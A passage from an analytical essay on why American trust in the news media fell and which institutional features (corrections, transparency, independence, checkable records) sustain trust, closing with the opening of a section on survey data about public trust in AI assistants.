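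Schudson also points out that Americans lost trust in most of their institutions over the same fifty years, including the federal government, banks, organised labour and organised religion. An explanation that mentions only journalism is therefore probably incomplete. He also thinks trust in the press was too high to begin with, given how readily newspapers of the early 1960s repeated official falsehoods, so a fall to a more sceptical level would be an improvement.

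This last argument justifies only some of the fall. Healthy scepticism means trusting accurate reports and doubting inaccurate ones. An answer of "none at all", which 34% of Americans gave Gallup in 2025, doesn't distinguish between them. The other doubts are good reasons to ignore small changes from year to year, but much weaker reasons to dismiss a drop of about 40 points over half a century on a question whose wording has not changed.

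### Attacks by politicians, and tabloid news

Gallup has no readings between 1976 and 1997, so its polls can't show when in that period 19 points of the fall happened. The General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, covers those years. In its results, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the press fell from 28% in 1976 to about 18% by 1987 and about 10% by the late 1990s. So the decline was well under way in the early 1980s, long before most people had heard of the internet.

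In *Why Americans Hate the Media and How It Matters* (2012), the political scientist Jonathan Ladd argues that the high trust of the mid-twentieth century was unusual. From the 1950s to the 1970s, the two parties were not far apart and few companies competed to supply the news. Politicians had less reason to attack the press, and networks could keep their viewers even when the news was dull. Later the parties moved apart, and their leaders attacked journalists more often. Cable channels also arrived, and news programmes that were losing viewers turned to crime, scandal and celebrity.

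Ladd tested both parts of this argument with survey experiments, randomly assigning respondents to see politicians' criticism of the press, tabloid-style coverage, or neither. Respondents who saw either one trusted the press less than those who saw neither. Because the assignment was random, the material must have caused the difference. Ladd's other survey evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker, because people who already dislike the press may seek out its critics.

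An experiment of this kind shows that attacks *can* reduce trust, but not how long the effect lasts outside the survey or how much of a fifty-year decline it explains. The best available way to judge its part in the decline is to check whether trust fell when the attacks and the tabloid stories appeared.

The early record gives little support to the idea that attacks on the press lower trust in it. In 1964, supporters of Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, were already convinced that the television networks were against him. Safire heard Nixon declare "the press is the enemy" at least a dozen times. Yet Gallup's measure of trust in the news rose from 68% in 1972 to 72% in 1976. The obvious reason is the Watergate scandal, which showed that the reporters Nixon attacked had been right about him. If so, the effect of an attack depends a good deal on who turns out to be telling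 the truth.

The timing is also a problem for the idea that tabloid news reduced trust. In 1998, American news organisations covered President Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky for months, yet trust that year and the next was 55%, the highest Gallup has recorded since it resumed asking. The damage may have been slow, or people may have complained about the coverage but still trusted it because the affair was real.

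Political attacks on the press explain the gap between the parties much better than tabloid stories, which should annoy everyone about equally. Republican leaders have run against the press, on and off, since Goldwater, and Republican voters lost trust first and lost the most. But in 1952 it was a Democrat, Adlai Stevenson, who complained about a "one-party press", and Schudson thinks he had a point, since newspaper owners overwhelmingly backed Republican candidates.

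Trump's attacks on the press after 2016 coincided with a surge of trust in the news among Democrats, who seem to have rallied to the press because he opposed it. Their trust did not surge again when he returned to office in 2025. It went from 54% in Gallup's 2024 poll to 51% a year later. The reason for the difference is unclear.

### The hostile media effect

Partisans may also distrust the news because of how they watch it. In 1985 the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, an experiment on 144 Stanford students. Some favoured Israel, some favoured the Arab side, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. All watched the same six segments of American television news about the 1982 massacre of Palestinian civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. A Lebanese militia had carried out the killings while Israeli forces surrounded the camps,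 and commentators disagreed about how much Israel was to blame.

The pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, while the pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour. Each group noticed far more material that helped the other side, and expected the segments to turn neutral viewers against its own position. Partisans who knew more about the subject tended to see more bias.

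Later researchers named this tendency the hostile media effect. The 1985 experiment shows that a partisan's complaint is poor evidence of bias, since at most one of the two groups could have been right about which side the coverage favored. It doesn't prove that the coverage was fair, because it had no independent measure of fairness.

Anger from both sides doesn't show that a story is fair, though journalists like to conclude that it does. Committed supporters of one side would find something to resent even in a story badly slanted towards them.

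The effect helps explain the Reuters Institute's finding about impartial news. The 45% who want news without a point of view could include both a strong Republican and a strong Democrat. If they read the same carefully balanced report on immigration, each may decide that the reporter favors the other side, even though both sincerely want impartial news. AI companies that promise neutral answers may get the same reaction, since they are making that promise to the same people.

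The hostile media effect doesn't easily explain the decline, though, because human psychology presumably worked the same way in 1976, when 72% trusted the news. For the effect to lower trust over time, the number of strong partisans must have grown, or their feelings must have hardened. Both are plausible, given how far the parties have moved apart. But in its simple form the effect should make both sides distrustful, and in 2018 three-quarters of Democrats trusted the media. Explaining the gap between the parties also requires some influence from politicians or partisan outlets.

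### Reporters became harder on the powerful

Another possible cause is that journalism improved. From the late 1960s reporters explained and investigated more, and transcribed less. Schudson collects evidence that they also became more critical. The political scientist Thomas Patterson found that leading outlets covered presidential candidates of both parties more and more negatively between the 1960s and the 1990s. The sociolinguists Steven Clayman and John Heritage and their colleagues found that the questions journalists asked presidents at press conferences grew more assertive between 1953 and 2000, and after 1968 never fell back to the level of the 1950s and early 1960s.

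Schudson argues that better journalism lowers trust because people dislike hearing their own side criticised and don't much enjoy good news about the other side either. An aggressive press gives everybody more to dislike, because it eventually criticises every party's heroes.

The timing fits this explanation, since journalism changed gradually from the late 1960s and trust declined gradually from the late 1970s. The explanation would also work outside America, because studies of Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France found reporting changing in the same direction. But critical coverage of both parties can't by itself explain why one party's supporters lost so much more trust in the news than the other's.

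If this explanation is even partly right, a source can lose trust by becoming more trustworthy. Readers need reporters to ask presidents hostile questions, but some readers will hold those questions against the reporter. Schudson adds that modern reporters identify their sources more often, so readers have less need to take a reporter's word. But readers also have more reason to argue, because a reporter who explains events makes bigger claims than one who records them.

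Schudson suspects that education played a part as well. Far more Americans go to college than in the 1950s, and colleges teach students to question what they read. But in the Medill Local News Initiative poll, 48% of graduates said that most journalists try to report as accurately as possible, compared with 30% of people with no more than a high school diploma. Any scepticism that college teaches doesn't seem to extend to journalists' motives.

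### Partisan broadcasting after 1987

From 1949 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, had a rule called the Fairness Doctrine that required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable hearing. A station that broadcast three hours of conservative talk a day without airing opposing views risked trouble keeping its licence. The commission dropped the rule in 1987. Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went national the next year, and Fox News opened in 1996.

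By the General Social Survey's measure, more than half of the fall in trust between 1976 and the late 1990s had already happened by 1987, so the repeal, which many people blame for the decline, can't have started it.

Talk radio's criticism of the press explains the party gap much better. Limbaugh and his imitators spent hours every week telling a mostly Republican audience that mainstream journalists were liberals who could not be trusted. Their listeners received the same treatment as the subjects in Ladd's experiment, but daily and for decades. As one would expect, the gap grew to its full size after such programmes became popular.

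It is less clear how much of this the repeal itself caused. Schudson says it opened the way to talk radio and later to Fox News. That seems right for talk radio. But the rule applied to stations using the public airwaves, and Fox News is a cable channel, so keeping the rule would probably not have stopped it.

Distrust may also come first. Ladd argues that people who distrust the mainstream press seek out partisan outlets, so part of Limbaugh's audience was suspicious before it tuned in. Others needed little prompting from broadcasters. The political scientist Katherine Cramer spent years listening to conversations in rural Wisconsin, where people strongly resented the state's cities. As Schudson notes, the news media play no role in her account, in which people learned their politics from their neighbours.

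### Real errors

The simplest explanation is that people stopped trusting the news because it kept getting things wrong. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism scholar Scott Maier asked people named in stories in 14 American newspapers to check those stories. They found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories, one of the highest rates in nearly seventy years of such studies. They considered a newspaper less credible when they found more errors or more serious ones.

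This is good evidence that errors reduce trust among people who can spot them, but most readers can't. Someone reading about a zoning dispute across town won't know that the reporter got the acreage wrong. That is how the *New York Times* could be wrong about Russia from 1917 to 1920 without its readers noticing, and how newspapers could repeat official lies in the 1960s, when trust was high. If errors alone determined trust, trust should have been low in both periods.

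Readers do notice scandals. The drop to 44% in 2004 is the one most likely to have been caused by real mistakes. That May, the *New York Times* told its readers that some of its reporting on Iraqi weapons before the invasion had not been rigorous enough. In September, CBS News broadcast a story about President George W. Bush's military service using documents it was later unable to authenticate. Gallup was polling within days of the broadcast. But 2004 was also a bitter election year during a war, and one drop is not enough to separate these causes.

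It may matter more that trust didn't come back. Trust in the news is fragile because readers can seldom confirm an accurate story about a distant event, while a false one makes headlines when it is exposed. A few famous errors could therefore do lasting damage even if the average story was getting better.

Errors also don't easily explain the gap in trust between Republicans and Democrats, since the two failures of 2004 hurt opposite sides. The weapons stories had helped the Bush administration's case for war, and the CBS story attacked Bush. Republicans and Democrats probably remember different failures.

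### The Republican rebound of 2026

Republicans' trust nearly tripled in the year to September 2026, from 8% to 22%, which nothing above would have led anyone to expect. A 14-point rise is too big to be sampling error. If Gallup polled about 300 Republicans each time, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than seven or eight points. The 8% in 2025 may have been unusually low, but 22% is also well above the 12% of 2024 and is the highest figure for Republicans since 2015.

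In *U.S. Media Trust*, Gallup's report on the poll, Saad (2026) identifies Republicans as the main source of the overall rise. Fischer calls the rise a sign of optimism but doesn't offer a cause, so the possible explanations have to be tested.

Republican trust in the press never rose above 21% during Trump's first term, and it was at its record low in September 2025, when he was president again. Having a Republican president therefore doesn't seem to be enough to raise it. Schudson observes that people have more confidence in institutions when their party runs them, and some of that confidence might still extend to the press.

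There is little sign that the attacks on the press had eased off. Later in September 2026, the White House barred several outlets, and CNN, MS NOW and Politico were soon in court trying to stop Trump from reviving the ban. Gallup had finished polling by then, so the ban could not have affected the results, but it does suggest that the administration was still hostile to the press.

Conservative critics' explanation for the earlier low could, in reverse, explain the rebound. In Fox News' *American trust in media reaches record low in new Gallup poll*, Tim Graham of NewsBusters blamed the low on the mainstream media's bias against the Trump administration. By that reasoning, coverage must since have become friendlier to the administration, or at least seemed so to Republicans. One major newsroom did change conspicuously in October 2025, a month after the record low, when the owner of CBS News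 appointed Bari Weiss, a well-known critic of the mainstream press, as its editor-in-chief. Any link between her appointment and the rebound is a guess. YouGov's finding that trust in most individual outlets fell in 2026 also makes it harder to believe that Republicans had come to trust the familiar outlets more.

I think the remaining explanation, Schudson's point about the vague object, fits the evidence best, if only because it assumes so little. Republicans' answers could have changed without their opinion of any newspaper or channel changing, if more of them thought of outlets they like when they heard "mass media". Gallup could test this cheaply by asking people which outlets they had in mind.

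Whatever the cause, the new trust is fairly shallow. In an October 2026 NORC poll for the Medill Local News Initiative, 77% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats said that most journalists try to manipulate the news. Only 11% of Republicans said that most journalists try to report it as accurately as possible, half the share who had told Gallup a month earlier that they trusted the media. Unless the two samples were very different, some of the Republicans behind the rebound are not convinced that most journalists even try to get things right.

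## Which institutional features keep public trust

Institutions that want to keep the public's trust usually rely on some mix of published standards, corrections, openness about methods, independence from owners and advertisers, outside accountability, and a record the public can check. A feature can make an institution more trustworthy without increasing the public's trust in it, or increase trust without making it more trustworthy. For example, a newspaper that hires a second fact-checker without telling readers deserves more trust but doesn't gain any. A rival may gain some by printing "rigorously checked" on its front page, even if it hires no additional fact-checkers.

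Some news organisations have stopped trying to win everybody over and now try to show that they deserve trust. Koloff's *Rebuilding trust* looks at the BBC, the *New York Times*, the Scandinavian publisher Schibsted and her own employer, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. All four believe that openness and contact with their audiences are essential to earning trust. Koloff admits that the academic research suggests this isn't working, though she is a little more hopeful.

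### Published standards

A published standard lets outsiders hold an institution to its own rules. When American newspaper editors banned opinion from their news columns in 1923, readers who found opinion there could cite the rule. But the editors' society had trouble punishing members who misbehaved. The hardest case was Fred Bonfils, co-owner of the *Denver Post*, who took money from an oilman and dropped his paper's attacks on the Teapot Dome leases. After years of argument, the society left compliance voluntary.

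A code of standards that nobody enforces is easy to publish, so careless newspapers can have one as readily as careful ones. By Goldman's arithmetic, a sign that good and bad sources are equally likely to show should not change anyone's trust. A code matters mostly because other checks depend on it, since a reader or a regulator can't show that a story breaks the rules if there are none.

### What it costs to admit a mistake

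A newspaper correction is meant to fix what readers believe and to reassure them that the paper looks for its own mistakes. People tell researchers that they value news organisations that admit errors, but experiments provide much stronger evidence that corrections fix beliefs than that they reassure readers.

Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed 2,862 people in the United States a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. The researchers based this on a real story that the CBC and the *New York Times* had both published and later retracted. They randomly assigned people to see a retraction from the CBC, a tweet from an outsider questioning the story, both, or neither. The table shows how the other groups differed from people who saw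 neither, on four-point scales.

| What people saw | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction only | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outside criticism only | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, criticism first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction corrected people's beliefs very effectively and reduced trust only slightly. Among people who saw neither message, 63% thought the claim was accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw only the criticism and 19% of those who saw only the retraction. Measured in standard deviations so that the two effects can be compared, belief improved by 0.91 and trust fell by 0.12.

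Even a small loss of trust gives editors a reason not to retract mistakes. If nobody has noticed the mistake, a retraction lowers trust by 0.11 points, while silence leaves it unchanged. If a critic has already pointed the mistake out, retracting it increases the loss from 0.06 points to between 0.14 and 0.17. Retracting before the critic speaks doesn't seem to help, because the order of the two messages made no measurable difference to trust. The loss was largest among people who trusted the media most to begin with, the audience a newspaper has the most reason not to upset.

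The experiment used only one obscure story, from a broadcaster that few Americans know, and measured trust only straight after the correction. The critic asked pointed questions but proved nothing, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an outlet hides an error and gets caught, which could damage trust badly. In an earlier Swedish experiment that Freitag and colleagues cite, a correction about the price of a water park had no effect on trust, so small corrections may neither harm trust nor build it.

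Journalists can lose trust by correcting other people's mistakes. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile, with 1,472 participants, in which political fact-checks reduced false beliefs but also made people trust the news less and see the media as more biased. The effect was stronger when the fact-check contradicted something that suited the reader's politics. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes a study with a similar result. The researchers suggest that journalists give more detail and avoid the language of "debunking".

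Readers may be right to trust an outlet slightly less after a retraction, since learning that the CBC published a false story tells them something about how reliable it is. But counting corrections can mislead readers when they compare outlets. Suppose a careful newspaper gets two stories in a hundred wrong and corrects both, while a careless one gets six wrong and corrects one. A reader who counts corrections will choose the careless paper. Real newspapers correct few of their errors. Maier, who surveyed newspaper errors, later reported that fewer than 2% of the flawed articles he studied led to a correction.

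Corrections don't fully undo the damage. Goncalves, Libgober and Willis (2023) found that people change their minds about a third less in response to a retraction than in response to equally informative new evidence. They attribute this partly to retractions being harder to use, because a retraction is information about other information. So a newspaper does more for its readers by checking a story before printing it than by retracting it afterwards, even though readers won't notice the benefit.

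Nieman Lab, writing about the CBC experiment, argues that a short-term loss of credibility is "a risk they should be willing to take". That is good advice for newsrooms that care about informing people, but it doesn't change the incentive, and an editor with falling sales may not follow it.

### Explaining how a story was made

Openness about methods should affect readers' trust more directly. For example, a story about lead in a town's water might carry a box explaining why the newspaper looked into it, whom the reporter interviewed and which laboratory tested the samples. Readers who see how much work went into the story should find it more credible.

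Features that news organisations add to their stories to build trust sometimes work. Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* (2019) reports a test on more than 1,200 people by the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas, working with *USA Today* and the *Tennessean*. People who saw a story with an "explain your process" box rated the news organisation as significantly more reliable. A second box, which linked a partisan political story to one with the opposite slant, gave inconclusive results.

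The benefit seems to depend on how prominent the box is. Less conspicuous versions made no difference to 753 people reading a mock news site, or to 321 readers of three other newspapers. *The more, the better?* tested several such tools in two experiments with 2,262 people and found that they had no effect on the credibility of the article or the newspaper, and that readers' general scepticism about the media mattered more. A sample of 321 could easily miss a small effect, but 2,262 people should have been enough to reveal an effect large enough to matter in practice. The first of two experiments in Koliska's *Trust and Journalistic Transparency Online* (2022) suggested that openness in its current form may not increase trust. The Reuters Institute's *The mirage in the trust desert* reviews the wider research and calls it "pretty damning". Openness most often has no effect, sometimes has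 a modest benefit, and sometimes reduces trust.

One reason is that many readers never see the box. *Designing for Trust* tracked the eye movements of 90 people as they read local stories about suicide and found that the design of the box affected whether they looked at it. Better design might fix that, but readers would still have no way to check what the box claims, which is a more basic weakness. A careless newspaper can also call its process "rigorous".

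Jelani Cobb, the dean of Columbia's journalism school, has urged journalists to show audiences how they work. The Reuters Institute's *These newsrooms are trying to boost trust through transparency. Is it working?* reports that he worries as much about the public's trust in "other dishonest brokers" as about its distrust of journalists. A box explaining how a story was reported on an honest newspaper's website does little to reduce trust in dishonest brokers, since people who rely on them may never visit the site.

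### O'Neill and John on the limits of openness

O'Neill gave a general explanation for such disappointments in one of her 2002 lectures. Openness removes secrecy, she argued, but deception does more to damage trust, and an institution can publish a great deal and still deceive people. Publishing masses of documents that nobody can sort or assess only confuses them. She also warned that people who expect others to read everything they write may become evasive, which makes the public record less honest.

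For O'Neill, disclosure helps only people who can assess it. If a newspaper quotes a senator and links to a recording of the interview, a reader can check within a minute whether the quotation is fair. If the newspaper instead posts 4,000 leaked spreadsheets, it has disclosed far more, but most readers are no better able to judge the story. An accountant might be, and other readers could then rely on the accountant. Disclosure can therefore protect people who never look at the documents, as long as someone competent does and would tell them about a problem.

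In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be open, transparent, sincere or honest, and that insisting on such duties is dangerous. He starts from how laypeople can learn from scientists without following the evidence. They need to believe that scientific institutions let a claim through only if it meets scientists' standards, and that a claim which meets those standards is good enough for laypeople to accept. They can believe both without knowing how scientists work day to day.

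John worries that openness can reduce trust in science because many people have a false picture of how good science works. They may imagine that researchers follow a fixed method and have no personal stake in the outcome. When they then see the judgement calls, rivalries and rude emails, they conclude that these scientists have broken the rules, and stop believing claims that meet scientific standards.

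In the "Climategate" affair of 2009, someone hacked and published emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. In one email, a researcher mentioned using a "trick" to "hide the decline", which sounded to many readers like a confession of fraud. Among scientists, a "trick" can just mean a neat technique, and the decline was in a set of tree-ring data that had stopped matching measured temperatures. Moore (2018) discusses the case in a reply to John, and is uneasy about John's attitude to the public. He observes that experts and laypeople often distrust each other, and recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer.

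Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects the view that experts may lie or withhold information to keep the public's trust. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that secrecy tends to backfire, because people lose trust once they suspect that an institution is hiding things from them for their own good. *Lying increases trust in science* accepts part of John's diagnosis. It argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, so the surest way to raise trust at present would be to lie. It recommends teaching people that science is fallible, so that ordinary mistakes no longer shock them.

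John is probably right that openness can destroy trust that scientists deserve. But his case against openness is weaker as practical advice, because it works best if scientists can keep their methods private, and at East Anglia they couldn't. One official inquiry into the leaked emails found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty and rigour but criticised them for not being open enough. Earlier openness might have made the leak much less damaging.

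The first of the layperson's two beliefs also has a problem. A public that trusts an institution without looking inside it will keep trusting it if its standards slip, unless some outsider can look. John does say that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking", which roughly means asserting things because they would like people to believe them, but someone has to be able to catch them doing it.

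### Wikipedia, where a few people check for everyone

Wikipedia is a good test of O'Neill's condition because it lets anyone inspect almost everything. Articles are supposed to cite published sources. Anyone can see every past version of a page, who changed it and the editors' discussions about it. A non-profit foundation runs the site without advertising, so no advertiser can threaten to leave over an unflattering article.

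Many people thought the idea of Wikipedia absurd in its early years. In 2004 Robert McHenry, a former editor of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, compared it to a public restroom, whose visitors don't know who used it before them. The next year the journalist John Seigenthaler discovered that his Wikipedia biography had falsely linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Someone had written the claim as a joke, and it had been online for about four months.

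Later that year, the journal *Nature* asked experts to review 42 pairs of science articles without telling them which encyclopedia each came from. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, with four serious errors in each. *Britannica* disputed the method. The test also covered only science, where Wikipedia had plenty of knowledgeable volunteers. The result was still much closer than the restroom comparison would suggest. In a 2014 YouGov poll in Britain, 64% of people said they trusted Wikipedia's authors to tell the truth, compared with 61% for BBC journalists.

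Very few readers check Wikipedia's references. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues studied the English edition's traffic in 2020 and found that people clicked on a reference about once in every 300 page views. But at that rate, a page with 30,000 views a day still gets about 100 clicks. If a citation doesn't support the text, one of those readers may notice and can fix the article immediately, which improves it for later readers who don't check.

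Wikipedia also seems to avoid much of the loss of trust that comes with corrections. Editors fix errors without announcing them to people who came to read about something else, and the old version stays in the page history for anyone to see. A newspaper can't copy this entirely, because it owes readers an explicit correction if it has wrongly told them that a named person is a murderer.

The system fails when competent checkers are missing or when the checkers themselves distort the content. One contributor to Chinese Wikipedia invented large parts of medieval Russian history over about a decade, in more than 200 articles with impressive references to works few readers could look up. On Croatian Wikipedia, a group of nationalist administrators controlled much of the content for years, according to a 2021 report for the Wikimedia Foundation. Both editions used much the same software and open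 page histories as the English one, which made the frauds possible to discover but did not ensure that anyone would look for them.

### Public broadcasters and independence

Independence should protect a source from people who would gain from a false report. A newspaper that depends on car advertisements has a reason to avoid criticizing car dealers. Public service broadcasters such as the BBC are supposed to be free of that pressure because they get most of their money from taxes or a compulsory fee.

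The Reuters Institute's *Do people think public service news is good for their country?* (2026) asked people in 26 countries whether news from public service broadcasters has a positive or negative effect on their country. On average, 37% called the effect positive, 22% called it negative and 35% took neither view. Answers varied widely by country. In Norway, 58% called the effect positive and 10% negative, while in Serbia 22% called it positive and 45% negative.

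Among people who thought public broadcasting had a negative effect, 71% objected to influence by politicians and other interests, while 47% said the news wasn't trustworthy. Even people who approved of public service news were often unsure of its independence. A majority of them described it as free from political and commercial influence in only three of the 26 countries: Sweden, Australia and the United States.

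Public funding relieves an institution of one kind of pressure but can expose it to political pressure, since politicians set the budget and often choose who runs it. Slovakia's government abolished the country's public broadcaster and replaced it with one that critics say it can control more easily. Slovaks on the left, in the centre and on the right now think public service news does more harm than good.

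In most countries, people on the right have a lower opinion of public broadcasters than people on the left. In Britain, positive answers exceed negative ones by 18 points on the left but trail them by 36 on the right. Even in Finland, where both sides are favourable on balance, the margin is 63 points on the left and 18 on the right. The exception is Italy, where the left is more hostile after changes at the broadcaster Rai that many people saw as tightening political control under a right-wing government. Italians seem to be reacting to who they think is in charge, although the survey data aren't enough to prove it.

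Some of the hostility may also reflect who works in the newsroom. Deborah Turness, a former chief executive of BBC News, said in February 2026 that she doubted BBC journalists would vote for the anti-immigration party Reform in the same proportion as the country. She said they therefore had to work harder at being impartial (quoted in the Reuters Institute's main summary). Independence from owners and advertisers does not prevent staff from sharing an outlook.

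The survey asked about the effect on national life, which is not quite the same as trust. Opinion in Britain and the Czech Republic was evenly divided on this, yet most people in both countries regard their public broadcasters' news as trustworthy. Trust in news generally accounts statistically for 72% of the variation between countries in views of public service news, but that doesn't show which causes which. Norway has a more independent broadcaster than Serbia, but it is also richer and has had much calmer politics.

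### Credit rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies offer evidence of what happens when a source is paid by those it judges. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. For decades investors paid for these grades, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead.

The two big credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers at different times, which created a natural experiment. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds in the 1970s. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Both agencies were judging the same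 companies throughout, so the change in who paid is the most likely explanation.

Rating agencies were much more tempted to give generous ratings to mortgage securities, which banks made by pooling thousands of home loans and selling claims on the repayments. A few large banks brought the agencies most of this business and could take it to a competitor if they disliked a rating. In 2007, a Standard & Poor's employee wrote to a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

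Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's gave triple-A collateralized debt obligations, complicated securities often built from mortgage debt, a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. By the agency's own later figures, about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

Investors had trusted these ratings, perhaps because the agencies had most of the other features that institutions rely on to keep trust. Their published codes of conduct promised independence. They also published much of their methodology, and O'Neill's warning proved right. Bankers were best able to assess the models, and they used them to design securities that would only just qualify for the top grade. Most investors had neither the data nor the time to notice.

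The agencies also had a long public record, but it was mostly for ordinary corporate bonds, which they had rated reasonably well for decades. Mortgage securities were newer. While house prices kept rising, almost none of them defaulted, whatever their quality, because a borrower in trouble could sell the house or borrow more against it. A perfect record from those years was therefore little help in predicting what would happen when prices fell. Once they did fall, trust in the ratings collapsed within about a year.

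Credit rating agencies faced little outside accountability. A 2006 law gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission more power over the agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Other regulations limited what banks and some investment funds could hold based on ratings, so many investors had to use ratings whether or not they trusted them.

Outside accountability can do damage as well as good. In her lectures, O'Neill complained that British schools, hospitals and police forces had to meet so many targets that they served the targets rather than pupils, patients and the public. She wanted overseers who understand the work well enough to judge it. An overseer also needs the power to act, and must not depend on the institution or on anyone who wants to control it. The American regulator lacked the power to act. In Slovakia, the government has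 power over the broadcaster and an interest in how it covers politics.

### Weather forecasts and a record anyone can check

Unlike most other experts, weather forecasters have an audience that finds out the next day whether they were right. People judge them on hundreds of forecasts a year by looking out the window. In YouGov's polls, the Weather Channel was the most trusted American news outlet every year from 2022 to 2025.

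Quick results also help forecasters improve, because they can compare each forecast with what happened and correct their methods. Since the 1980s, weather forecasts have gained about a day of useful range per decade, so a five-day forecast is about as accurate as a four-day forecast was ten years earlier. Much of this gain came from better satellites and computers, but meteorologists could tell which changes helped because they measured the accuracy of their forecasts.

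One common score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards honesty. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and announces q. The score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster announces, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 if she announces 30%, and 0.30 if she announces 60% to be on the safe side. Over a few hundred forecasts, such exaggeration noticeably raises the average score.

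The public doesn't judge forecasts this way. People get angry when it rains on a picnic after a dry forecast, but hardly mind when a predicted shower doesn't come. Silver found that when the Weather Channel announced a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. The channel admitted to exaggerating small chances, because viewers would otherwise think they meant no chance at all. The National Weather Service, which has less need to please viewers, gave more accurate probabilities. So even in a field with fast public feedback, some of the most popular forecasts were deliberately biased, and it took someone with the full record to show it.

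Weather forecasters also benefit because a forecast of rain favors neither political party. Climate scientists use much of the same physics, but their predictions take decades to test and have large political consequences, and Americans' trust in climate scientists divides sharply by party. The comparison can't show how much of that division comes from the slow feedback and how much from the politics. But it suggests that a newspaper could not become as trusted as a weather forecaster just by keeping better records, since much of what it reports is both disputed and hard for readers to check.

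### Features that raise both trust and trustworthiness

Two features plausibly do both. The first is a record that people can check against outcomes, as long as the outcomes come soon, cover the kind of question people are asking, and include hard cases as well as easy ones. Weather forecasts meet all three conditions, while the ratings of mortgage securities before 2007 met none.

Independence from people with a stake in the answer also helps keep public trust, as long as the public can see it. The bond ratings of the 1970s are good evidence that independence improves judgement. The evidence that it raises trust is weaker and comes mostly from critics' complaints about public broadcasters. Openness can also help keep trust where competent people check the content, as they do on the busier parts of Wikipedia. Outside accountability makes a source more trustworthy if the overseer has knowledge,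 power and independence, but there is less evidence that the public notices.

Corrections make a newspaper more trustworthy but slightly lower readers' trust in it, at least in the short run. Published standards do little for trustworthiness or trust unless someone enforces them. Both corrections and standards could help more as part of a record that outsiders can check. Suppose an outside body checked a random sample of every newspaper's stories each year against the paper's published standards and announced the error rates. A careful newspaper with two errors in a hundred stories would then look better than a careless one with six, however many corrections each had printed, and the careful paper's editor would have less to fear from printing them.

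## How people come to trust AI assistants

About half of American adults use AI assistants, which pollsters usually call chatbots, but few say they have much confidence in the answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49% use chatbots. Gallup's *Use of AI to Get News in U.S. Is Rare* reports that in May only 7% relied on AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for news and information. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a summer poll of 1,036 adults, 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that across 48 countries and territories, 10% of people get news from chatbots each week and 20% trust the news they give.

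These results conflict less than they seem to, because the pollsters asked about different things. Pew's 49% includes people who only use a chatbot to draft emails. About four in ten adults use one to search for information, and 13% use one for news. Gallup's 7% leaves out the 12% who rely on AI "some" and the 23% who rely on it "only a little". AP-NORC's 9% leaves out the 41% who were somewhat confident. As with trust in the news, the headline figure depends on which answers are counted. Gallup could have reported that 42% of Americans rely on AI at least a little, and AP-NORC that half have at least some confidence in it.

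Survey results on trust also depend on whether respondents have used the chatbots they are judging. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who get news from chatbots trust that news, compared with 17% of people who don't use chatbots for news. Because users are only a tenth of the sample, the overall figure of 20% mostly reflects the opinions of non-users. About three in four people who say they trust news from chatbots don't get any from them in a typical week.

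The gap between users and non-users doesn't show that experience creates trust. People who already trusted chatbots were probably more likely to try them, and someone who gave up after a bad answer now counts as a non-user. AP-NORC's trend is slightly better evidence that familiarity helps. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in information from AI fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, as use spread. But the assistants also improved in those two years, which may explain the drop.

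### Trusting the company, the news and the answer

People can distrust AI companies and still believe what an assistant tells them. In a 2026 CNN poll that ABC News reported, 69% of Americans trusted AI developers "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. About half of adults use the developers' products, so the users must include many of these people. O'Neill noticed that people also rely on professions they tell pollsters they distrust.

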